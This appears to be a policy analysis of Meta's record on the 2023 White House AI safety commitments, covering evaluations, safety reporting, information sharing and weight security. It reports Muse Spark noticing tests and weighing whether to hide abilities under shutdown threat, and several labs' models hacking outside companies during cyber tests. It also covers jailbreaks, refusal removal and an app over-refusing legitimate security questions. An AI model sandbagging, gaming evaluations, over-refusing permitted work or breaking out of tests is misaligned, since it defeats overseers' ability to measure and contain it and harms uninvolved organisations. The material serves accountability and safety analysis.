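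Apollo Research's findings make all of these results harder to interpret. It reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed, meaning the model often recognised it was taking a test. In Meta's own checks, the model voiced suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% from internal ones. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave with users. Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or had informed the decision to launch.

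A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. When Meta told Muse Spark that high scores might lead to restrictions or shutdown, its accuracy on chemical and biological questions dropped by two to four percentage points. With the strongest threat, the model considered whether to hide its abilities in the written reasoning of 15% of samples. On the actual chemical and biological tests, it said it suspected a test in at most 2.1% of samples. Meta also found that the model's scores matched what one would expect from its general ability, but acknowledged that it could not rule out a model clever enough to fake a credible set of scores.

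Meta repeated some of this work for later versions. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and concludes that the risk levels stayed the same. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes pre-deployment interviews with the model about its training.

### Which version of an open model to test

Before the Muse models, Meta's main releases were open, so users could change them. Simon Lermen and two colleagues showed in late 2023 that cheap retraining could remove most of the refusals from Llama 2's chat model while leaving its general abilities intact. Users of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 did not need this retraining, because Meta also published base versions without the safety training it gave the chat models.

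Red-teaming a chat model with its refusals in place shows how often an ordinary user will run into harmful answers. It doesn't show what a determined attacker could get from the weights. To find that out, a company can test two kinds of altered model:

- A helpful-only model, which has not had the training that teaches it to refuse. This shows what the model already knows.
- A maliciously fine-tuned model, which the company has deliberately retrained on dangerous material. This also shows how much an attacker could add.

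Meta's description of the Llama 3 uplift studies doesn't indicate that it used models with their refusals removed. If the models refused some of the participants' questions, the studies would have understated what the same people could do with a copy altered to remove those refusals. Meta did make a serious attempt to bring out the models' abilities by giving them search tools and scientific papers, but this doesn't replace removing the refusals.

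Developers can test the worst case before an open release, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3. It also compared the retrained model with open models that other companies had already released.

Meta used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. It left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". This is sensible for a hosted model, but the same reasoning implies that Meta should include malicious fine-tuning in its tests of every model whose weights it publishes, including the Llama models. Meta's safety case for Muse Spark also would not apply to an open release, because it depends on refusals that users could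 train away and on monitoring that Meta could not do on other people's machines. Meta promised additional reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts.

Muse Glimmer is the first test of this. *Muse Glimmer* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that scores 35 on Artificial Analysis' index, well short of the 57 scored by Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.2. NVIDIA's page for the model includes results on safety, chemical and biological benchmarks, alongside results for two open models from Google and Alibaba. Benchmarks on the released model are useful, but they don't show what someone could do with it after retraining.

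### Comparing a model with what is already available

Meta responds to such concerns by arguing that models should be compared with tools people already have. In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that because models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than what people can quickly find with a search engine. Meta built the Llama 3 uplift studies around the same comparison.

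The wording of pledge 1 gives this argument some support. Companies committed to examine how systems "lower barriers to entry" for weapons, and a model lowers a barrier only if it makes something easier than it was. Even a model that never refuses a chemistry question adds little danger if its answers are no better than a library's.

The argument's weakness is in how Meta applied it. Measuring how much a release adds to the tools already available requires comparing those tools with whatever an attacker can make from the weights. Comparing a search engine with a model whose refusals are intact measures only what the model adds before anyone removes its safeguards. The baseline also rises as companies publish capable models. Each new model then adds little compared with the last, so a series of releases could greatly increase risk without any one of them failing the test. Supporters of open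 release can reply that withholding a model achieves little when others have already released similar ones, which is often true for a company that trails its rivals.

On the tests of practical obstacles to a biological attack, an unnamed open-weight model scored 56% and Muse Spark scored 50%. The two tied at 92% on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 67% to 53% on chemical threats. Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what anyone could already download, but it classed the unprotected model as high risk and released it only with safeguards.

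### Verdict

Meta met pledge 1 as the company interpreted it. It red-teamed its major releases, using both outside experts and its own staff, and in 2024 ran uplift studies that went beyond what the pledge required. If "the current industry frontier" in the scope clause moves as models improve, the pledge may not have covered any of these releases, in which case Meta did more than it had promised.

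If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, the pledge covered Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. Meta then had to give significant attention to self-replication, but its spokesperson said it had no specific test for this in the year it released the 405B model. On this reading, Meta kept the pledge only if tests of hacking and autonomy count as attention to self-replication. Meta interprets the pledge that way, which is generous. Meta has since covered tool use well, but the summary of its Muse Spark tests still lists no test for self-replication.

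Meta's failure to report tests of altered Llama models does not count against it under pledge 1, which does not mention them. The Seoul commitments drop the list of five risks, which makes the general promise to red-team easier to keep, but they are stricter about misuse because paragraph I commits companies to considering how well their safeguards hold up under "foreseeable use and misuse". This misuse was foreseeable by July 2024, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, because outsiders had already shown that people could remove the refusals from Meta's models.

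## Reporting what models can do, and the other trust pledges

Testing a model does little for the public if the company keeps the results to itself. Pledge 6 addresses this by committing Meta to publish a report on every significant new release that the scope clause covers. Under the White House text, each report should include:

- the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them
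- limitations serious enough to affect what the model is suitable for
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial tests that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to release

Pledge 6 is the easiest to check because it requires Meta to publish reports. It still gives Meta some discretion, since it sets no deadline, does not define "significant", and only lists what a report "should" include.

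### What Meta published with each model

Meta's safety documents got thinner between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, then much longer with Muse Spark.

| Model | Main documents | Timing | Safety results | Fairness or bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Research paper and model card | Release day | Figures, with named rivals | Figures for several demographic groups |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Research paper and model card | Release day | Figures, with unnamed rivals | Not a focus |
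| Llama 3.3 | Model card | Release day | Methods, but no red-teaming results | None |
| Llama 4 | Model card and launch post | Release day | Methods and brief conclusions | Figures on political balance only |
| Muse Spark | Safety report of about 140 pages | Dated 20 days after launch | Figures for severe risks and attacks, none for everyday content | A claim about ideological bias, without figures |

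The Llama 2 paper, which predates the pledges, contained all four kinds of material listed above. People judged the model's answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, and Meta published how often the answers broke its safety guidelines, alongside figures for rivals such as ChatGPT. Meta also measured how positively the model wrote about people of different genders, races, religions and political views.

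Meta released the first Llama 3 models with a model card and published the Llama 3 paper later, alongside Llama 3.1. The paper reported how often the 405B model produced harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests, but Meta hid the names of the competing models. The paper covered fairness much less than the Llama 2 paper did.

Meta appears never to have published a technical report on Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) has a title much like that of Meta's Llama 3 paper, but it is an independent survey of public material. It came out nine months after Llama 4's release and still drew on Meta's launch post and model card. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* (December 2025) also cites the model card for how Meta acquired its training data. Both would presumably have cited a fuller account if Meta had published one.

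The Llama 4 documents cover part of the pledge. Meta published benchmark scores for both models in areas such as coding and image understanding. The model card text in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists suitable uses, such as captioning images and generating data to improve other models, and rules out illegal uses, uses that break Meta's policies, and use in languages the card does not name.

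The coverage of safety and bias is much weaker, with only brief conclusions on safety. On bias, Meta wrote in the launch post that the model refused to respond on contested political and social topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and took a strong political side about half as often. Political balance is one kind of bias, but these figures don't measure whether the model treats people differently because of their race or sex.

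Meta's claims about Llama 4's abilities also drew criticism. Its launch post cited a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, but the score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta had not released. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary on the launch, called the results fake. That is too strong, because Meta did mention the experimental version, but many readers would have assumed that the score belonged to the model they could download. Critics also accused Meta of training its models on test questions, which a Meta executive denied at the time (Fortune, 2026).

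### The Muse Spark report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is by far the company's most detailed safety document, and many of its results are unflattering. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similar attacks that sought help with hacking succeeded in 9.0% of attempts against Muse Spark and 31.7% to 59.0% against the others.

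Meta also reported limitations that ordinary users would notice. In its default mode, the Meta AI app refused 30.3% of legitimate questions about cybersecurity. Muse Spark also estimated poorly how likely its answers were to be right, as did all the rival models Meta tested. Pledge 6 calls for such findings, but Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 documents had few of them.

It is unclear whether the report was available at launch. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's launch-day post of 8 April, describes the report as if it were already available, but the report is dated 28 April. Meta may have published it late or replaced an earlier version. The report's reference list gives access dates of 30 March and 5 April for two sources, so Meta's staff were evidently working on it before the launch. Meta dated the Muse Spark 1.1 report 9 July, the day of that model's release,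 and added a section on general abilities such as coding and health.

The report omits some of Meta's evaluation results, although the launch post said it contained "all of our evaluation results". Meta tested the app for everyday harms in dozens of categories, several languages and different media, with stricter rules for users under 18. It published neither the rates at which answers broke its rules nor the limits it had set for those rates, only the conclusion that the app had met its requirements in every category. It discussed two categories (suicide and self-harm, and violent crime) but gave no figures for them.

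Meta noted that companies differ in their methods and policies, so it does not treat comparisons between them as a measure of relative safety. This is a good reason not to rank companies on these tests, but it doesn't explain why Meta withheld its own rates.

Meta also claimed in the launch post that Muse Spark was "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias", but its report has no section on the subject. The closest thing is a test in which the model predicts which answers people in five countries would prefer, based on their age, gender, education and nine earlier choices. Muse Spark predicted correctly about 40% of the time in every country, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test measures how well a model adapts to its users, and a model could do well on it and still discriminate.

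### The two points Meta lost on Llama 3.3

Wang and colleagues gave Meta's public reporting five points out of seven, based on the Llama 3.3 model card. Nearly every company earned two of those points, since all 16 reported their models' capabilities and all but Apple listed prohibited uses. The point for safety evaluations looks generous, because Meta earned it partly with studies of the wider Llama 3 family. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia did not get that point because they gave no results for weapons.

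Meta lost one point on societal risks because it reported nothing in the card about fairness or bias, the two examples the pledge names. The demand was reasonable, as IBM and Nvidia both earned the point.

Meta lost the other point on adversarial testing because it described how it had red-teamed the model but did not disclose what the testers found. Google lost the same point for listing three types of outside testing without their results. Describing the methods shows that a company made an effort, but people need the results to judge whether the release was a good decision.

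Meta would probably have earned the point for adversarial testing if the researchers had scored Llama 3.1 405B instead, because that model's paper reported the results of the uplift and hacking tests. That would have given Meta six points out of seven on public reporting, the same as Google and Amazon. Meta might still have lost the point on bias.

### Can outsiders test the weights instead?

Supporters of open release could reply that detailed reports matter less when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then test the model. This argument works fairly well for a model's abilities. Artificial Analysis published benchmark results for Muse Glimmer the day it was released, scoring it 21 points above Llama 4 Maverick, though Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access. The confusion over Maverick's LMArena score also came to light partly because other companies were hosting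 the released weights, so people could compare them with the version on LMArena.

The argument works much less well for safety, for several reasons:

- Outsiders can usually start testing only after the release, whereas pledge 6 concerns the tests that a company used to decide whether to release the model at all.
- Some of the most important tests are expensive and sensitive. Few outsiders could repeat Meta's Llama 3 weapons study.
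- Independent tests can't reveal what Meta knew. The White House text gives as its reason for pledge 6 that users should understand a system's "known capabilities and limitations", and only the company can disclose what it already knows.
- Many people use these models through Meta's apps, which add instructions and filters. Tests of the weights alone don't show how the app behaves.

Llama 4's weights have been public since April 2025, but outsiders still have only Meta's conclusions about its weapons tests. Independent testing is a valuable check on a company's report but a poor substitute for it. The argument that outside testing can replace reporting also doesn't apply to Muse Spark, because Meta has kept its weights private.

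### Labelling AI-generated audio and images

Meta earned all four points on pledge 5. Wang and colleagues gave it the audio point for AudioSeal, a watermarking technique that can locate AI-generated speech within a recording. It earned the image point for visible labels on realistic AI-generated pictures, and the third point for saying it was building tools to recognise, at scale, markers that follow two industry standards, C2PA and IPTC. The fourth was for helping the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, develop standards for showing where content came from.

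The third point seems lenient because it rests on Meta's description of tools it was still building, while the same researchers gave Meta no credit for stated intentions on weight security. Meta received the audio point for introducing a technique, which is not quite the same as using it in every product.

### Research on societal risks and work on large problems

The heading of pledge 7 gives priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy. In the paragraph beneath it, the companies "recognize the importance" of avoiding harmful bias but do not include bias in what they then commit to, so none of Wang and colleagues' four indicators tests for research on it.

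Meta earned three of the four points. It had released safety tools and research, published a privacy guide for generative AI, enlarged its privacy teams and worked with child-safety organisations. It did not earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", which only Google and Inflection earned. Google had documented that its trust and safety team carried out pre-launch reviews, and Inflection's safety team had the authority to block malicious users. Meta supported teams that build safety tools, such as the Llama Guard filter, but the researchers found no information about the resources or authority of the team that monitors bias, misinformation and security threats.

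It's hard to see how a company could break this promise, and nearly as hard to prove that one had kept it. A company that halved the team could argue that the remaining staff had more influence than before. The best evidence of compliance would be a case where the team objected to a launch and won, but companies seldom publish their internal disputes. The researchers' criterion, a named team with documented resources or authority, is sensible, but a company could satisfy it by adding a paragraph to its website. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers overall, both failed this indicator, which suggests that it mostly measures how companies describe their teams.

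The pledge to advance privacy has the same weakness. Meta's Muse Spark report included a test of whether a model reveals personal details in settings where they don't belong. Muse Spark scored 78.3% on a strict measure of such disclosures, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.9% and GPT-5.4 5.1%. Meta said the test included uses its app didn't yet offer. Under the pledge, one could say that Meta advanced privacy by running the test and publishing a bad result, or that it failed to do so by releasing a model that performed this badly.

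Pledge 8 covers three activities, and Meta earned points for two. Wang and colleagues credited it for a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University on AI and climate change, and for a free deep learning course developed with Georgia Tech. None of the 16 companies earned the third point, for helping citizens understand AI. Meta had held a forum where randomly chosen members of the public gave their views on the principles that should govern chatbots, but the researchers decided that this did not improve people's understanding of AI.

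### Verdicts

Meta missed **Pledge 6, on public reporting,** because of Llama 4. The pledge covered Llama 4 Maverick if the scope clause fixes the frontier at its July 2023 level. Meta published neither the results of its red-teaming nor any figures on fairness beyond political balance. It could argue that its brief conclusions on weapons and hacking count as results, or that Maverick was out of scope because it trailed the leading models of the day. The second argument would be awkward because Meta had cited Llama 2, an out-of-scope model, as evidence that it was keeping the pledges. Meta came much closer to meeting the pledge with Llama 3.1 405B and Muse Spark, where the main gap was bias. Llama 4 does better under the Seoul commitments, which require companies to report only capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

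**Meta met Pledge 5, on labelling AI-generated content**, judging by evidence up to December 2024. The evidence for its detection tools is weaker than the rest.

**Pledge 7, on research into societal risks, is not verifiable.** Meta has published safety and privacy research, but the promise is too vague for public evidence to show whether the company kept it.

**Pledge 8 (society's greatest challenges).** Meta kept this pledge only if continuing earlier work counts, as its 2023 overview implies. Both of Meta's points rest on work that predates the pledges. Even if that work counts, Meta's case is weakest on the promise to help citizens understand AI.

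## Sharing safety information with companies and governments

Some safety information should not be included in a public report. For example, a working method for getting past a model's refusals would help other developers fix their models but would also help attackers. Pledge 2 covers such information, and its heading commits companies to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities, trust and safety risks, and attempts to get around safeguards.

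The paragraph beneath the heading commits companies to less. Its main firm promise is to set up or join a forum or other mechanism for developing and adopting shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks, but the paragraph doesn't require any exchange. Companies also promise to engage closely with governments, civil society and academics, but only "as appropriate". A company could therefore comply with the paragraph's wording by joining a standards body, even if it never warned anyone about a risk.

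Wang and colleagues set a higher bar, closer to the heading. They split the pledge into four indicators, and Meta satisfied three.

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it (of 16) | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 7 | Yes |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | No |
| Has set up or joined a forum or mechanism | 16 | Yes |
| That forum shares information about risks | 6 | Yes |

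The last figure is uncertain, because the paper gives 37.5%, which is six companies, but its text counts seven.

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST, the US government's standards agency, set up in 2024 to involve companies and researchers in its work on AI safety. The researchers who scored the companies gave no credit for the consortium on the other indicators because they found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information, and were not sure that members used it to warn each other about risks.

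### Other companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for frontier AI safety, in July 2023, days after the White House ceremony. Meta and Amazon joined ten months later. The Forum's *Updates* dates the announcement to 20 May 2024, the day before Meta signed the Seoul commitments.

Pledge 2 has no deadline, but the White House said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately", and ten months is a long time by that standard.

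Meta may not have been eligible to join the Frontier Model Forum at first. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, limited membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Llama 2 fell well short of that definition. The current criteria, in the Forum's *Membership*, are looser and call for evidence that a company has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

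But the pledge did not require Meta to join this forum. In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development and whose work includes safety benchmarks. If the alliance counts as a forum for shared standards, Meta met the pledge's main requirement in less than five months. However, the alliance was a poor place to exchange warnings about the most capable models, because the companies that made most of them had not joined.

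When Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, Nick Clegg said that membership would let the company focus on "identifying and sharing best practices", according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*. The forum's early public work fits that description. In July 2024 it published two short papers, one on basic security practices and one on evaluating frontier models for safety, and in August it published a progress update.

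In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies, including Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. This was 20 months after Meta signed the White House commitments, though the companies may have shared such information informally before the agreement.

Outsiders can see who belongs to the forum, what it publishes and that the agreement exists, but not how often Meta sends a warning or whether it acts on the ones it receives. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because companies would share much less if they expected the press to report it. But the forum could publish how many warnings its members exchanged each year, and how many members had sent one, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

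Meta's open releases make its part in this exchange more important. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, used open models, some of them derived from Meta's original LLaMA, to generate strings of text that defeat a model's refusals. Many of the same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A weakness that Meta finds in Llama may therefore also affect its competitors' models. Warnings from competitors are less useful to Meta, because it can fix its own apps but not the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded.

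### Governments

The government bodies best placed to receive this information are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI Safety Institutes. They test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, ideally before companies release them.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Meta and other companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given the UK institute early access to their next models. Clegg told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. It is unclear whether Meta has since given the UK institute early access to any model. Microsoft announced a testing agreement with the UK institute in May 2026, according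 to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

Clegg's position was reasonable, and it fits the Seoul commitments Meta signed the following month, which have companies share sensitive details with their home governments. But by the same argument, Meta's record with the US institute matters more, and that record is thin.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024 that let it test their models directly. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing with governments, because the researchers counted only non-public information. They didn't count government contracts, testimony to Congress or investigations by regulators. They acknowledged that a company may not be allowed to disclose what it has shared with a government, so Meta's zero does not prove that it shared nothing.

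In May 2026 the US institute signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements go well beyond ordinary customer access. Fox Business reports that developers often give the institute versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

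*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a June 2026 New York Times report that the Trump administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for review, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June invited companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before they went to trusted partners. Meta hoped to sign an agreement soon, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026). Begeek's *Meta isolé face au durcissement du contrôle des IA aux États-Unis* quotes Meta spokesman Francis Brennan as saying the company shares the administration's goal of American leadership in secure AI. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since.

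In July 2026 Meta reported that, without safeguards, it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 met its "high risk" threshold for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. The US institute wants to examine these kinds of ability. This weakens one argument Meta could make in its defence, that the government had less to learn from its models because they trailed the leaders.

Meta could also argue that a government doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. This is true of the Llama models, and it gives officials better access than they would have to a closed model. But access before release matters more for open models, because a company can restrict a closed model if a government finds a serious danger after release, while nobody can recall published weights. The argument also doesn't apply to the hosted Muse Spark models, which the government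 can use only as a customer would unless Meta signs an agreement.

The accord that Meta signed with the White House in September 2026 may change some of this. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a later meeting with officials, they agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Outside auditors hired by Meta would see some of its internal evidence, but they would not replace government testers with access to classified information about weapons.

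### Publication as a form of sharing

In its 2023 overview, Meta claimed that publishing documents about Llama 2 counted as sharing information. Wang and colleagues did not accept this claim and credited such documents under pledge 6 instead.

Meta has a case for counting publication as sharing, because the pledge doesn't require the sharing to be private. A published paper reaches companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, governments without testing institutes, and the academics and civil society groups that the pledge also mentions. Publishing a model's weights shares more than a paper does, because any competitor can study the model itself.

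Public disclosure can also prompt other companies to act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the public disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. OpenAI may also have warned other companies privately.

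There are stronger reasons to side with Wang and colleagues:

- If publishing a model card satisfied pledge 2, the pledge would add almost nothing to pledge 6, which already requires public reports.
- Some of the information that pledge 2 names is unsafe to publish. Meta accepts this: in its Muse Spark 1.1 report it withheld the full details of its safeguards against weapons misuse because disclosing them would weaken the protection.
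- Companies usually publish safety reports when they release a model. A dangerous capability may appear months earlier, during training, when other developers and governments would have more time to prepare for it.

Meta's interpretation of the pledge works for the part about common standards, since companies normally spread good practice by publishing it. It works badly for the part about attempts to get round safeguards, because a responsible company would leave the most useful details out of a paper.

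### The August 2026 testing incident

On 5 August 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's systems. Meta did not publicly name the hacked company.

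Meta attributed the event to Irregular, an independent testing firm it uses. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold reports that a spokesperson said a setup error by Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning the models had not broken out of a sealed environment, and that it had no open issues. It later published what it called key findings, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that they contained nothing new and did not give the total number of incidents.

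Pledge 2 exists for problems like this one. Three competitors used the same tester, and a fault that affected one of them was likely to affect the others. The speed at which the news travelled between them therefore matters, and Anthropic published enough dates for its own case to allow a comparison:

- On 23 July it began to review records of its tests, found signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations.
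- On 24 July it identified all three incidents.
- On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations.
- Later that week it made the incidents public.

Neither the date of the intrusion by Meta's model nor the date Meta learned of it appears to be public. Irregular knew by 27 July that another customer's models had reached the internet during its tests, and Meta's statement came nine days later. That delay is not long if Meta spent it checking its own records, but it would look worse if Meta had known for weeks.

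It is also unclear whom Meta told before it told the press. The White House had invited the company to a meeting on 4 August, the day before its statement, to discuss voluntary tests of how well AI models can hack, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). If Meta already knew about the intrusion, the meeting was an obvious chance to tell officials. Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter asking how Meta contains models under test, how it detects unusual behaviour in real time, and who approves weaker safeguards during evaluations.

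Meta's explanation is probably right about the immediate cause, and it resembles what the other companies reported. But a setup error explains only how the model got internet access, not why nobody stopped the model before it broke into a real company, which is what other developers would most need to know to prevent a repeat. Meta told Fortune that it was investigating and would publish a "full retrospective". None seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

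In April 2026 Meta had set itself a higher standard than this, promising in a post on how it builds and tests its most advanced models that its safety reports would cover "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". A test in which the model attacked an outside company clearly fell short, so Meta's own policy requires a detailed account, regardless of pledge 2.

Meta had published some relevant information beforehand. Its 9 July report gave Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 92.9% on the CyBench hacking challenges, up from 65.4% for the first Muse Spark. Readers could tell from this that the new model was much better at hacking, but not that it had hacked someone.

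In September Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety concerns but had increased its investment in safety, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of a problem. Meta may have had fewer incidents to investigate, but without the retrospective, outsiders cannot judge whether continuing was reasonable.

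### Verdicts

**Meta met its commitment to share safety information with other companies.** It joined a forum that develops shared standards, which is what the pledge firmly requires, and later signed an agreement to exchange warnings. It was slow to do both, and outsiders can't tell how much it contributes. The pledge would have been much stronger if it had required companies to share information, not just join a body that makes sharing possible.

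**We cannot verify whether Meta shares safety information with governments.** Meta joined the US consortium and has held talks with the administration, but there is no public evidence that it has passed on non-public safety information. It may have done so confidentially. One discouraging sign is that by June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the government test its models before release.

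Meta has published a great deal about its models, but this satisfies pledge 2 only if public documents count as information sharing, as Meta reads the pledge. They can reasonably count for standards and good practice, but mostly not for dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards. Meta's brief account of the August 2026 incident left out most of what other companies could have learned from it.

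## Protecting unreleased model weights

Pledge 3 commits Meta to protect its unreleased model weights, since warning others about a dangerous model does little good if someone steals it.

### What the pledge requires

The paragraph beneath the pledge's heading has four parts. Companies promise to:

- treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property, especially against hackers and insiders
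- limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it
- run a robust programme to detect insider threats, matching the protection they give their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets
- store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" that reduces the risk of "unsanctioned release"

The law firm WilmerHale gave rival companies and nation-states as examples of who might want to steal weights (*Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). The pledge doesn't specify which of these a company should be able to stop, although defending against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than defending against a competitor.

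The only fixed standard in this part of the pledge is how the company protects its own trade secrets, so a company that guards those badly could guard its weights just as badly and still comply. The standard is probably demanding for Meta, because the systems that rank posts and choose adverts are worth a great deal to it, but outsiders don't know how it protects those systems either.

The Seoul commitments reduce this to a single phrase about investing in safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights. Paragraph III, in the new part of the commitments, also gives robust security for unreleased weights as an example of how to keep risks below a company's thresholds.

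### Why a company that publishes weights could sign

Pledge 3 is meant to prevent releases that the company has not approved. It doesn't discourage open release, so it protects Meta's weights only until Meta decides to publish them. In effect, it protects Meta's ability to decide whether to release a model. If someone leaks a model during testing, Meta can't act on the test results, because it can't withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them.

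Meta has a weaker commercial reason than most of its competitors to protect unreleased weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has, so a theft threatens their main business. A thief who took a Llama model a month before its release would only have had it a month early. Strong security also slows down researchers, which is harder to justify for weights that will soon be public.

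This reasoning assumes that Meta always eventually publishes its models. In its launch post for Llama 4, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training, and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta then postponed the release. Behemoth may be the closest Meta came in the Llama years to having an unreleased model covered by even the strictest reading of the scope clause, although leading on several benchmarks does not show that it was more powerful overall.

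Meta has released Muse Spark in the sense that the public can use it through an app, but it has not published the model's weights. Because pledge 3 refers to unreleased weights, the natural reading is that it covers a hosted model's weights for as long as the company keeps them, including after it replaces the model with a newer one.

### The 2023 LLaMA leak

Meta had already lost control of one set of weights before it signed the commitments. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, the first of the Llama models, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided on each application separately.

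A week later, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the files. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also proposed adding the download link to Meta's own GitHub page.

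Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a way to "balance responsibility and openness". Meta also appears to have asked websites to remove copies. VICE reported that GitHub sent one user a notice relaying Meta's claim that the copy infringed its copyright. Such requests can take down a page, but they do little against a torrent, because people download pieces of the file from each other's computers.

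In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before distributing LLaMA. The model matched or outperformed much larger ones such as GPT-3, and CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model then available to the public. Using it to cause serious harm would have taken technical skill, but generating spam or disinformation with it was easy.

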